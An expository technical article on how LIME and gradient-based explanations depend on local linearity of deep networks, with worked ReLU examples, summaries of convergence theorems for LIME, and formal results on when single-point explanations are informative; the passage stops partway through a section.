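# Local linearity in LIME and gradient explanations of deep networks, and the formal guarantees available instead

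## What LIME and gradient explanations assume

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, and returns a score for each class. The network may have millions of learned parameters, and reading them tells a person very little about why it classified a particular photograph as "lion". Local explanation methods instead assign a number to each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a patient's blood pressure) to express how much that feature mattered to a single prediction. Gradient explanations rank the features by the derivative of the network's output with respect to each. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the network on altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) call it perhaps the most popular method of its kind in their survey *Explainable Deep Learning*.

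LIME and gradient explanations both approximate the network near one input with a linear function. A linear function gives each feature a fixed weight, so readers can see which features matter. Those weights are informative about the network only if the network is close to linear over the region that the reader takes the explanation to cover.

### Computing a gradient explanation

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation of a classifier's output at an input x0 as the gradient ∇p(x0), where p(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the positive class. The gradient is a vector with one entry per feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value shows how fast the probability changes.

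Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They start from a linear score, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as one long vector of pixel values. Here the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly non-linear in I, so they replace it near the image I0 by its first-order Taylor expansion:

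S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I0.

To get w, one runs the image through the network, picks the class of interest and propagates the derivative of its score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The map shown to the user displays the absolute value of each entry of w or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels. This takes a single backward pass, and few explanation methods need less computation.

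The explanation therefore depends on how accurate the approximation marked by "≈" is. A Taylor expansion is accurate in the limit as I approaches I0, but the formula doesn't specify how far from I0 it remains reliable. Baehrens and colleagues had already described a case where the gradient fails as an explanation. Three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the class, yet the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there. They suggest using the second derivatives, which recover the relevant direction but not its sign, though this also fails where the probability is flat.

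### The LIME procedure

LIME only needs to query the model and doesn't use its derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input using components a person can understand. The components are words for text and superpixels (patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour) for images. A vector of ones, x′, represents the input with every component present.

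1. Perturb: switch off a random selection of components, which gives a binary vector z′, and build the corresponding real input z (a text with words missing, an image with patches greyed out).
2. Query: run the model on z and record f(z).
3. Weight: give each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit: find the linear model that best reproduces the recorded answers from the binary vectors, with close samples counting for more.

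The coefficients of the fitted model, called the surrogate, are the explanation. In symbols, LIME returns

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the model under explanation, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question. G is the family of models simple enough to show to a user, and g is a candidate from it; in the standard version g is linear, g(z′) = w·z′. The function πₓ measures proximity to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any g with more than K non-zero weights. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error summed over the samples:

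L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D is a distance suited to the data, such as cosine distance for text, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

Although "local" suggests a small neighbourhood, LIME's default neighbourhood for images is wide. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure. LIME divides the image into superpixels and generates 1,000 samples, switching off each superpixel with probability 1/2 by painting it in its own mean colour. It then fits a ridge regression (least squares with a mild penalty on large weights), in which a sample's weight depends only on the share of superpixels switched off. With the paper's formula and the default bandwidth of 0.25, an image that has lost half its superpixels still gets a weight of about 0.50, against 1 for the original. With 100 superpixels,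 a sample has between 35 and 65 of them switched off more than 99% of the time. The surrogate therefore describes the network's behaviour on heavily masked images, since images that differ from the original in only one or two superpixels hardly ever enter the fit.

For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data, and z′ records whether a sample falls in the same bin as x (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). This makes the kernel width hard to set. If it is very large, LIME fits one linear model to the whole function. If it is very small, only samples from x's own bins carry weight, and because their binary vectors are identical, the best fit is a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that binning removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the gradient. Plots in *s-LIME* (2022)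 show the weighting producing an estimate far from the model's actual gradient.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) describe both methods as choosing the linear function with the smallest expected error over random perturbations of the input. The result is the plain gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian noise whose spread shrinks to zero and the error compares slopes. It is LIME when the perturbations switch components on and off and the error compares outputs. They add that, strictly, a surrogate with binary inputs does not approximate a function of continuous inputs, since the two have different domains. When LIME and the gradient disagree about an image, neither is necessarily wrong, because the gradient is fitted over an infinitely small neighbourhood and LIME over quite a large one.

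### Three claims behind the word "local"

Authors who justify these methods, and authors who attack them, often say that a network is or is not "locally linear". The phrase can stand for any of three claims:

- Differentiability: the network has a derivative at the input.
- Local linearity: one linear function approximates the network closely over the whole neighbourhood in use.
- A flat boundary: the decision boundary, meaning the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, is nearly flat close to the input.

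A gradient explanation requires the model to be differentiable, and it is informative about changes of a given size only if the model is locally linear over changes of that size. LIME does not require differentiability, since it can fit a linear surrogate to the outputs of any model, but its coefficients describe the model well only if local linearity holds over the samples. Ribeiro and colleagues write that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the prediction, and they propose estimating the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing it to the user.

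If a network is exactly linear over a region, any decision boundary inside that region is flat, because it is the set where a linear function takes a fixed value. But a flat boundary does not imply that the network is linear. Many classifiers turn a score into a probability by passing it through an S-shaped curve. If the score is linear, this bends the output but leaves the boundary flat and in the same place. Local linearity therefore depends on whether one explains the raw score or the probability.

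*An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (Shi, Du and Fan, 2020) conflates these claims. It states that LIME assumes a linear decision boundary near the input and that the local boundary is non-linear in most complex networks. Its evidence is the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. LIME's linear surrogate reached R² values between 0.32 and 0.63 for six predictions by Google's Inception image network. For an ocean liner to which the network gave a probability of 0.97, the surrogate returned 1.24, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. These poor fits are evidence against local linearity over LIME's samples, but R² does not measure the shape of the boundary. The paper's own method, which uses a curved surrogate, did better on all six predictions (0.59 to 0.98), but it also draws its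 samples differently, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the curvature alone.

### ReLU networks as patchworks of linear functions

ReLU networks, a very common kind, are differentiable at almost every input. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z, and if z is negative, it is off and outputs 0.

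Suppose now that every unit keeps its state. Each layer's ReLU step then amounts to multiplying some entries by 1 and the others by 0, which is a linear operation. With two hidden layers the network reads

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's and b's are the learned weights and constants and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which units are on. As long as D₁ and D₂ stay fixed, this is one linear function of x plus a constant. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. Its walls are flat, since a unit changes state where a linear function crosses zero, and the network as a whole is a patchwork of such regions that fit together without jumps.

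The derivative can fail to exist only on the walls between regions. These walls have no volume, so an input with continuous values practically never lies on one, and if it does, software applies a convention. Simonyan and colleagues' rule, for example, passes the derivative back only through units with positive input. Inside a region, the gradient gives the network's exact slope everywhere up to the nearest wall.

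Whether a ReLU network is approximately linear over a neighbourhood of useful size remains open, and depends on how many boundaries between linear regions cross the neighbourhood and how much the slope changes at each. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, although *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) notes that not every network can reach that limit. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) takes a geometric approach, starting from the number of pieces into which n hyperplanes split a space, and finds that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

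These results concern the maximum number of linear regions an architecture can produce. A trained network may have far fewer, and only measurement can determine how large they are around real inputs. A high count does not by itself mean that a linear approximation will be poor, because neighbouring regions may have almost the same slope, and a single linear function then fits well across many of them. If the slopes differ sharply, a single linear function can fit poorly across as few as two regions.

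### A two-feature example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6).

It predicts "yes" if f is above 0 and "no" otherwise. We want to explain its prediction at (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the square. There the second ReLU is off, so f = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and it predicts "yes".

The gradient at this point is (0.2, 0), so a gradient explanation ranks x1 first and gives x2 no importance. But raising x2 to 1 while x1 stays fixed lowers f to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and flips the class to "no". Moving x1 over its whole range with x2 at 0.5 never brings f below 0.5, so only x2 can change the decision by itself.

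The square contains two linear regions. Below x2 = 0.6 the function is 0.5 + 0.2·x1, with gradient (0.2, 0). Above that line it is 1.7 + 0.2·x1 − 2·x2, with gradient (0.2, −2). The function is differentiable at the input and exactly linear for changes of up to 0.1 in each feature, but not over a larger range. The decision boundary is a straight line across the square, x2 = 0.85 + 0.1·x1. The network would therefore pass a test for a linear boundary, but the gradient at the input would still be a bad guide to the decision, because it comes from the lower region and the boundary lies wholly in the upper one, where the slope is different.

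A surrogate fitted over a wider area ranks the features better but can still give the wrong class. If we draw samples evenly from the whole square, weight them equally, and use x1 and x2 themselves as the surrogate's inputs (a simplified LIME, without on/off components), the best linear fit has a weight of 0.2 on x1 and about −0.70 on x2. So x2 now ranks first, with the right sign. R² is about 0.71, higher than any value Shi and colleagues report for LIME on images. Yet at (0.5, 1), where x2 matters, the surrogate returns about 0.09, a "yes", while the network returns −0.2, a "no". If we sample only within 0.1 of the input, the weight on x2 goes back to zero.

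### Sufficient explanations and guarantees

Ras and colleagues consider it a drawback of LIME that the precision and coverage of its explanations "are not guaranteed". Instead of giving weights, an explanation can name a set of features and claim that they settle the prediction. Ras and colleagues describe a step in this direction called anchors, which are if-then rules that fix a few features so that changes to the rest should not affect the prediction. The strict version of this idea needs two definitions.

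A perturbation set is the stated set of changed inputs over which a claim is supposed to hold, such as all images that differ from the original by at most 0.05 in each pixel. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation, for class c at input x if the network predicts c for every input in the perturbation set that agrees with x on S. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the goal is to find a minimal explanation, which is no longer sufficient if any single feature is removed.

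In the example, let the perturbation set be the whole unit square. Holding x2 at 0.5 is sufficient to keep the class the same, because f is then 0.5 + 0.2·x1, which is at least 0.5 for every allowed x1. Holding x1 at 0.5 is not sufficient, because x2 = 1 gives "no". So {x2} is a sufficient explanation, even though the gradient put all its weight on x1. It is also minimal, because the class can change when neither feature is held.

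Which features are sufficient depends on the perturbation set. If each feature may change by at most 0.36, no permitted change reaches the boundary, so the empty set is sufficient, meaning that no feature has to be held fixed to preserve the class. Anyone asking for a sufficient explanation therefore has to state the neighbourhood in advance, whereas a gradient map leaves it unspecified.

Here, a guarantee is a proof that a claim holds at every point of the perturbation set. The line of algebra above is such a proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs. LIME uses a finite sample, so it provides no guarantee. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling around the input as one source of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. More samples reduce that uncertainty but still don't prove that a claim holds at every point.

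If each feature in the example can move by up to 0.38, just past the distance at which the class can first change, the inputs classified as "no" form a thin triangle in one corner of the perturbation set, covering about 0.28% of it. Someone who draws 1,000 points uniformly at random from the set will miss the triangle about 6% of the time and see only "yes" points, even though it is false that every point in the set is a "yes". At 95% confidence, 1,000 agreeing samples support only the claim that at most about 0.3% of the set behaves differently. That may be enough where rare exceptions do no harm, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for an exception. With thousands of features, a region can be far too small for random samples to hit and still be easy for a directed search to find.

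No one can do the algebra for a deep network by hand, so a program has to produce the proof. The program can use abstract interpretation, for instance, which computes with whole sets of values at once. The proof covers only the stated perturbation set, so a guarantee for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel does not cover a change of 0.06.

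## What has been proved about LIME and gradients

The oldest result relevant to gradient explanations is the calculus bound on the error of a first-order Taylor expansion. Later theorems describe what LIME computes, first for linear models and then for almost any model.

### The Taylor bound and the ReLU hinge

Suppose that the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most β near the input x, so that ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β·‖u − v‖ for any two points u and v in a ball around x, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Then every change δ that stays inside the ball satisfies

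|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ (β/2)·‖δ‖².

At the point x + tδ on the straight line from x to x + δ, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most βt‖δ‖. The function's rate of change with respect to t therefore differs from the linear prediction by at most βt‖δ‖². Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the error bound (β/2)‖δ‖².

Halving the change cuts the bound to a quarter, so the linear approximation is very accurate for very small changes. But ‖δ‖ grows with the number of features changed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.05 makes ‖δ‖² about 376. To guarantee an output error of at most 0.1 for such changes, β would have to be below about 0.0005. The bound covers the worst direction, so the actual error may be far smaller.

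For a ReLU network, no finite β works over a neighbourhood that contains a hinge, which is a boundary between linear regions where the slope changes. In the two-feature network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6), the derivative with respect to x2 jumps from 0 to −2 at x2 = 0.6. Two points 0.001 apart on either side of this hinge have gradients that differ by 2, a rate of 2,000 per unit of distance, and the rate grows without limit as the points move closer together. Inside a linear region β is 0, so the bound guarantees zero error up to the nearest hinge but gives no guarantee beyond it.

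Smoothing the ReLU's kink makes β finite, but β may still be too large to give a useful bound. The function log(1 + exp(kz))/k approximates ReLU closely when k is large, and its second derivative is at most k/4. If this function replaces the second ReLU with k = 100, β is 50. When x2 changes by 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5), the bound then allows an error of 0.25, while the actual error is about 0.014.

A cruder bound holds for every ReLU network. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient has a maximum length L, and the error of the Taylor expansion is at most 2L·‖δ‖. But the output itself can change by at most L·‖δ‖, so the bound allows an error twice as large as the biggest change the explanation might need to describe. A useful bound must account for how much the gradient varies near the input, which depends on the trained weights.

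### Tabular LIME on a linear function

LIME's surrogate needs its own analysis because it isn't a Taylor expansion. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg analyze the easiest case, a linear model f(z) = a·z + b. They assume that LIME draws its samples z from a Gaussian with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ for every feature, and that the bin boundaries are quantiles of that Gaussian. Each sample gets the weight exp(−‖z − x‖²/(2ν²)), where ν is the bandwidth, and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients.

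Under these assumptions the surrogate's coefficients settle down as the number of samples n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The limit has a closed form, which rearranges to

wⱼ = aⱼ · (mⱼ − m̄ⱼ).

Here mⱼ is the weighted average of feature j over the samples that fall in the same bin as x, and m̄ⱼ is the weighted average over the samples outside that bin. The surrogate receives only a 0 or a 1 for each feature, so it can estimate only the average difference in output between samples inside the bin and samples outside it.

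A feature that f doesn't depend on has aⱼ = 0, so its coefficient is zero. The sizes of the other coefficients are harder to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f = 10·z1 − 10·z2 with ten features, 10,000 samples and ν = 1. The eight unused features got coefficients near zero, but the two used ones got about 11.4 and −4.1, even though f is linear everywhere and its partial derivatives with respect to those two features are equal in size. The coefficients differ in size because the multiplier mⱼ − m̄ⱼ, which depends on where x sits in relation to its bins, varies from feature to feature.

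The multiplier can also be zero, and LIME then omits a feature that matters. This happens when the weighted samples are centred exactly on the midpoint cⱼ of x's bin, which requires

ν² = σ² · (xⱼ − cⱼ)/(cⱼ − μⱼ).

Some bandwidth makes the coefficient zero whenever the bin's midpoint lies between xⱼ and the mean. For example, if a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is cut into quartiles, the bin just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.674 and has its midpoint at 0.337. If xⱼ = 0.5, a bandwidth of about 0.69 sets the coefficient to zero, however large aⱼ is. In Garreau and von Luxburg's ten-feature experiment, changing ν from 1 to 0.53 set the second feature's coefficient to zero while the first feature's stayed clearly non-zero, so the smaller bandwidth had not reduced the whole surrogate to a constant.

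The surrogate's output at x is also wrong in general. Rearranging the formula shows that it converges to f(m), where m is the weighted average of the samples in x's own box (the set of points that share all of x's bins). The error is then a·(m − x), which is zero only when a·x = a·m. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because every point in the box has the same binary vector and so gets the same value from the surrogate. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the errors clustered around the predicted non-zero value. A poor fit at x on tabular data therefore doesn't prove that the model is non-linear.

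Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that a bound on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) near x could replace the assumption of linearity, as long as ν is not too large. They don't prove this, though the coefficients for a smooth non-linear model of Boston house prices roughly agreed with their formula. A bound on the Hessian is the same kind of assumption as a finite β. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero inside each region and doesn't exist on the walls, so the extension would not cover a neighbourhood containing a wall.

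### Tabular LIME on any bounded function

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, drop linearity altogether. They only require f to be bounded over the range of the bins, which every ReLU network is when that range is finite. They also use the weights of the standard software, which depend on how many features have left x's bins. The limit is again a difference of averages:

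wⱼ = (weighted mean of f over samples with zⱼ in x's bin) − (weighted mean of f over samples with zⱼ outside it).

This theorem does apply to deep networks, but it establishes only what LIME estimates, not whether the estimate describes the network near x. Neither f(x) nor the gradient at x appears in the formula. With d features and the default bandwidth of √(0.75d), a sample that shares none of x's bins still has a weight of exp(−2/3), about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that shares all of them. The averages therefore cover the whole range of the training data, with only moderately more weight on the region around x.

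The samples depend on x only through its bins, so any two inputs in the same box get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. An input just across a bin boundary may get a very different one, even though the network may bend sharply in the middle of a box and not at its edge.

For a linear f with the default weights, the coefficient is aⱼ times the gap between the mean of x's bin and the average of the other bins' means. The bandwidth drops out, so it can no longer make the coefficient zero, but the number of bins can. Take training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and cut into four bins, whose means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input in the third bin gets 3.33·aⱼ, one in the fourth gets 10·aⱼ, and one in the first gets −10·aⱼ. The minus sign is correct for what LIME measures, since being in the lowest bin lowers the output if aⱼ is positive, but someone who reads the coefficient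 as a slope will get the direction wrong. With five bins, the middle bin's mean and the average of the other four means are both 0, so an input in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero whatever aⱼ is. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this in an experiment with ten features, where all ten coefficients fell to nearly zero when they used five bins instead of four.

For non-linear models, the bandwidth still matters and can even change a coefficient's sign. In a kernel model (a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions) trained on wine data, the same feature appeared to have a positive or negative influence depending on the bandwidth, a setting that the person reading the explanation may never see.

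Another of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples shows that LIME can be wrong even where the model is perfectly linear. They trained a regression tree with two inputs on a function that is flat except for one bump. Far from the bump, the tree is constant and its gradient is zero. Yet LIME gave the first feature a large positive coefficient at distant inputs whose first coordinate fell in the same bin as the bump's. Some of LIME's samples in that bin land on the bump, which raises the bin's average prediction. They expect such alignments to be rarer in high dimensions.

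For any bounded f that doesn't use a feature, that feature's coefficient converges to zero. The converse fails, as the five-bin example shows, so a zero coefficient is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

The convergence theorem also requires more than 10¹⁶ samples for ten features, four bins and outputs between −1 and 1, whereas LIME's default is 5,000. In the paper's experiments, LIME came close to the limit with 5,000 samples, but the models were much simpler than a deep network.

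### LIME without bins averages the gradient

Much of this odd behaviour comes from the binning. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies C-LIME, a variant without binning. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, queries the model, and fits a linear model in the original features by ordinary least squares. The paper compares C-LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

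The two methods have the same limit. The coefficient of feature j is

wⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, f(z))/σ² = average of ∂f/∂zⱼ over the noisy copies z.

The first expression is the usual formula for a least-squares slope, a covariance divided by a variance. The second follows from Stein's lemma, which uses integration by parts for Gaussian noise. The theorem is stated for any function, but the lemma requires one that can be recovered by integrating its derivative. A ReLU network meets this condition because it is continuous and the boundaries between its linear regions have zero volume. A random forest fails it because its output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere even though a least-squares line fitted across the steps can have a nonzero slope.

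*s-LIME* shows that the fitted coefficients tend to the gradient at x as the neighbourhood shrinks, provided f is differentiable at x and the samples come from a continuous distribution that concentrates on x. For a random forest, the coefficients become zero once the neighbourhood is small enough, which is mathematically correct but useless to the user.

For a deep network, the slope of C-LIME's surrogate is thus the network's average slope over the noisy inputs, whether or not the network is close to linear there. An average slope of zero can come from a flat function or from steep slopes that cancel. Only the spread of the slopes or the error of the fitted line distinguishes the two cases.

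Agarwal and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly the explanation can change between inputs. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the explanations at x and x′ differ by at most G/(2σ)·‖x − x′‖. Wider noise gives a more stable explanation, and as σ shrinks to zero the bound goes to infinity, as it must for a ReLU network whose gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions. A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. A method that returned the same weights for every input would be perfectly stable, and a wide σ gains stability by averaging over many regions whose slopes may differ.

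### Images: LIME and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui derive the corresponding limit for images, where there are no bins. When the bandwidth is large, a superpixel's coefficient is the network's mean output with the superpixel present minus its mean output with it painted over. For a linear f with weight λᵤ on pixel u, the coefficient of superpixel J is

w_J = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in J,

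where x̄ is the fully painted-over image. If LIME paints each superpixel in its own mean colour, a superpixel of uniform colour gets a coefficient of zero even if its pixels carry large weights, because painting it over doesn't change the image.

A linear f remains linear in the on/off switches, so the surrogate would fit it perfectly. The low R² values that Shi and colleagues measured on images are therefore evidence that the network is non-linear over LIME's samples, and can't be an artefact of the kind that binning produces on tabular data.

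Applying the linear formula to a network requires a linear approximation of the network. Garreau and Mardaoui use the average gradient along the straight line between x and x̄ instead of the more obvious choice, the gradient at the input, for two reasons. First, the network's output doesn't change linearly between the two images, which they illustrate by plotting Inception's predictions along the line. Second, where a network is very confident, its probability output can be almost flat, so the gradient there is close to zero and carries almost no information. With the average gradient, the formula gives the sum of the integrated gradients over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is an explanation method that multiplies each pixel's change from a baseline image by the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input.

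The link between LIME and integrated gradients has been observed in experiments on deep networks, but not proved. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels with the highest LIME coefficients to the five with the highest integrated gradients, using 1,000 images per network. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.05 for two random lists. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell to 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 for networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3.

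An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, which is well above chance but too low for one method to replace the other. The decline is consistent with larger networks being less linear between x and x̄, although the image size and the dataset also change between the two groups. The geometry also gives a reason to expect disagreement, because the straight line fades all superpixels together, whereas LIME's samples combine some intact superpixels with some fully painted ones. The two sets of images have to give similar answers only if the function is close to linear.

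### Eight methods as local function approximation

Han and colleagues describe the gradient and LIME as best approximations g of the model f over random perturbations of the input x, and they extend this account to six other methods. All eight methods use a linear g, but they differ in how they perturb x and in what g has to match.

| Method | Perturbation of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
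| Gradient | Gaussian noise, spread shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of fixed spread | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of fixed spread | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | whole input scaled by a factor approaching 1 | slopes |
| LIME | features switched on and off, weighted by closeness | outputs |
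| KernelSHAP | features switched on and off, weighted by a rule from game theory | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | drop in output |

Even when f is linear, f(x) = w·x, the eight methods don't all return the same numbers. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature whose value is 0 gets no importance. On/off perturbations can also miss a dependence. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 both at x = 1 and when the feature is switched off, so LIME gives the feature no importance at x = 1, although the slope there is −π. This is a simple instance of a problem that Han and colleagues describe for periodic functions.

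Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns explanations used outside the neighbourhood they were fitted on. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the family G of simple models can achieve over the entire input domain. Then for any explanation g fitted on one neighbourhood of x, however small its error there, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

The proof constructs the second neighbourhood by finding the input x* at which g has its largest error anywhere in the domain and drawing samples evenly along the straight line from x to x*. The largest error on that line is the error at x*. This error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error of any model in the family, because g belongs to the family.

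For the two-feature network on the unit square, with error measured as the absolute difference in output, the best linear function has a maximum error of 0.24, so d(f, G) = 0.24. The Taylor expansion at (0.5, 0.5) has no error for changes of up to 0.1, but its error reaches 0.8 at x2 = 1, well above the minimum of 0.24 that the theorem guarantees.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It sets no limit on how far x* may be from x, so the "neighbourhood" in which the explanation fails can stretch across the whole input domain. It also concerns only the worst point, which samples might almost never hit. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem has no content. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for every neighbourhood at once, but it could hold for a deep network that is almost exactly linear within any distance a user cares about.

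Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions by a small network with three hidden layers, trained on life-expectancy data, and then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, altering these features should change the output very little. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two input-scaling methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A benchmark that deletes features therefore favours methods that delete features, and its results don't carry over to small continuous changes.

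### How the ranking depends on the width

The same dependence shows up within a single method. Take the two-feature network again and draw samples evenly from a square centred on (0.5, 0.5) that extends a distance h in each direction. Then fit an ordinary least-squares line with x1 and x2 as inputs. The samples vary the two features independently, so each slope is the covariance of that feature with f divided by the feature's variance, h²/3. The slope for x1 is 0.2 at every width. For x2 it is zero up to h = 0.1, where the square first touches the wall at x2 = 0.6, and from there on it is

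−(1 − 0.15/h + 0.0005/h³).

| Half-width h | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.432 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.704 | 0.71 |

The two features swap ranks at a half-width of about 0.164. x1 ranks first below that width and x2 ranks first above it, although the model, the input and the fitting method are the same. These values are exact for unlimited samples, so sampling noise does not cause the swap.

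Users can't tell from the fit which width to choose. R² is perfect at 0.1, drops to 0.60 at 0.25 and rises to 0.71 at 0.5. It rises because a long stretch of the steep slope lies beyond the wall in the largest square, and a tilted line captures more of that slope. Someone who picked the width with the best fit would choose 0.1 or less and conclude that x2 has no influence, although only x2 can reverse the decision by itself.

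With Gaussian noise, the ranking also depends on the sampling width. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the fitted slope then equals the average gradient, so the slope for x2 is −2 times the share of samples above the wall. This is about −0.05 for σ = 0.05 and −0.32 for σ = 0.1, so x1 ranks first at the smaller width and x2 at the larger. The equality is specific to Gaussian noise. In the square with h = 0.25, the average gradient for x2 is −0.6, but least squares gives −0.432, because with uniform samples it gives more weight to slopes near the centre.

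### What remains unproved for deep networks

None of these theorems bounds the gap between a trained deep network and its linear explanation over a neighbourhood of useful size. The Taylor bound holds only up to the first region boundary, and the limit results for LIME and C-LIME give formulas for the surrogate's coefficients but don't bound its error.

The architecture can't establish local linearity either. If the weight −2 in the two-feature network becomes 0, the network is linear over the whole square, and if it becomes −2,000, the change in slope at the same wall is a thousand times larger. Both networks have the same units and connections, so a theorem about every network with that architecture has to hold for both. A proof of local linearity would therefore have to use the trained weights or some property that training reliably produces. Without such a proof, only measurements on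 trained networks can answer the question. Impossibility proofs instead address what an explanation at a single point can reveal when the model can be any member of a rich class.

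## Proofs that explanations at a single point can be uninformative

A loan applicant who receives a score and a gradient, but not the model's weights, can only infer that the model is one of those that would produce both. If those models could behave in any way at all on other inputs, the gradient doesn't tell the applicant how a higher income would change the score. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning to define when an explanation is informative and proves which explanations meet the definition.

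### What makes an explanation informative

Let F be the class of functions that the recipient considers possible at the outset, such as all linear functions or all differentiable ones. The recipient learns the prediction f(x0) and then the explanation, for instance the gradient ∇f(x0). This defines two sets:

- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the same prediction at x0.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x0.

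An explanation that rules out no function at all is trivial. One could "explain" a prediction by repeating it, which is perfectly faithful to the model and adds nothing. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. The gradient of a decision tree is zero wherever it exists, so learning that it is zero at x0 only excludes trees with a split exactly at x0. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it makes the remaining class less complex:

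Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs from the data distribution, flip a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function g in the class that agrees best with the labels. Then

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ],

where the average runs over the inputs and the coin flips. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, a class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coin cancel out.

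With n = 1, the best g has the highest value at the input when the coin gives +1 and the lowest when it gives −1. R₁ is therefore half the gap between the highest and lowest possible values, averaged over inputs. An explanation that lowers R₁ narrows the range of outputs the model might give elsewhere. For linear functions, the gradient narrows this range to a single value, because a linear function is determined by its gradient and its value at one point.

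### Gradients over all differentiable functions

Proposition 4 of the paper assumes that F is the set of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, and that the data distribution has a positive density. Under these assumptions, the gradient at x0 is uninformative for every f in F, every x0 in the interior of the input space and every n.

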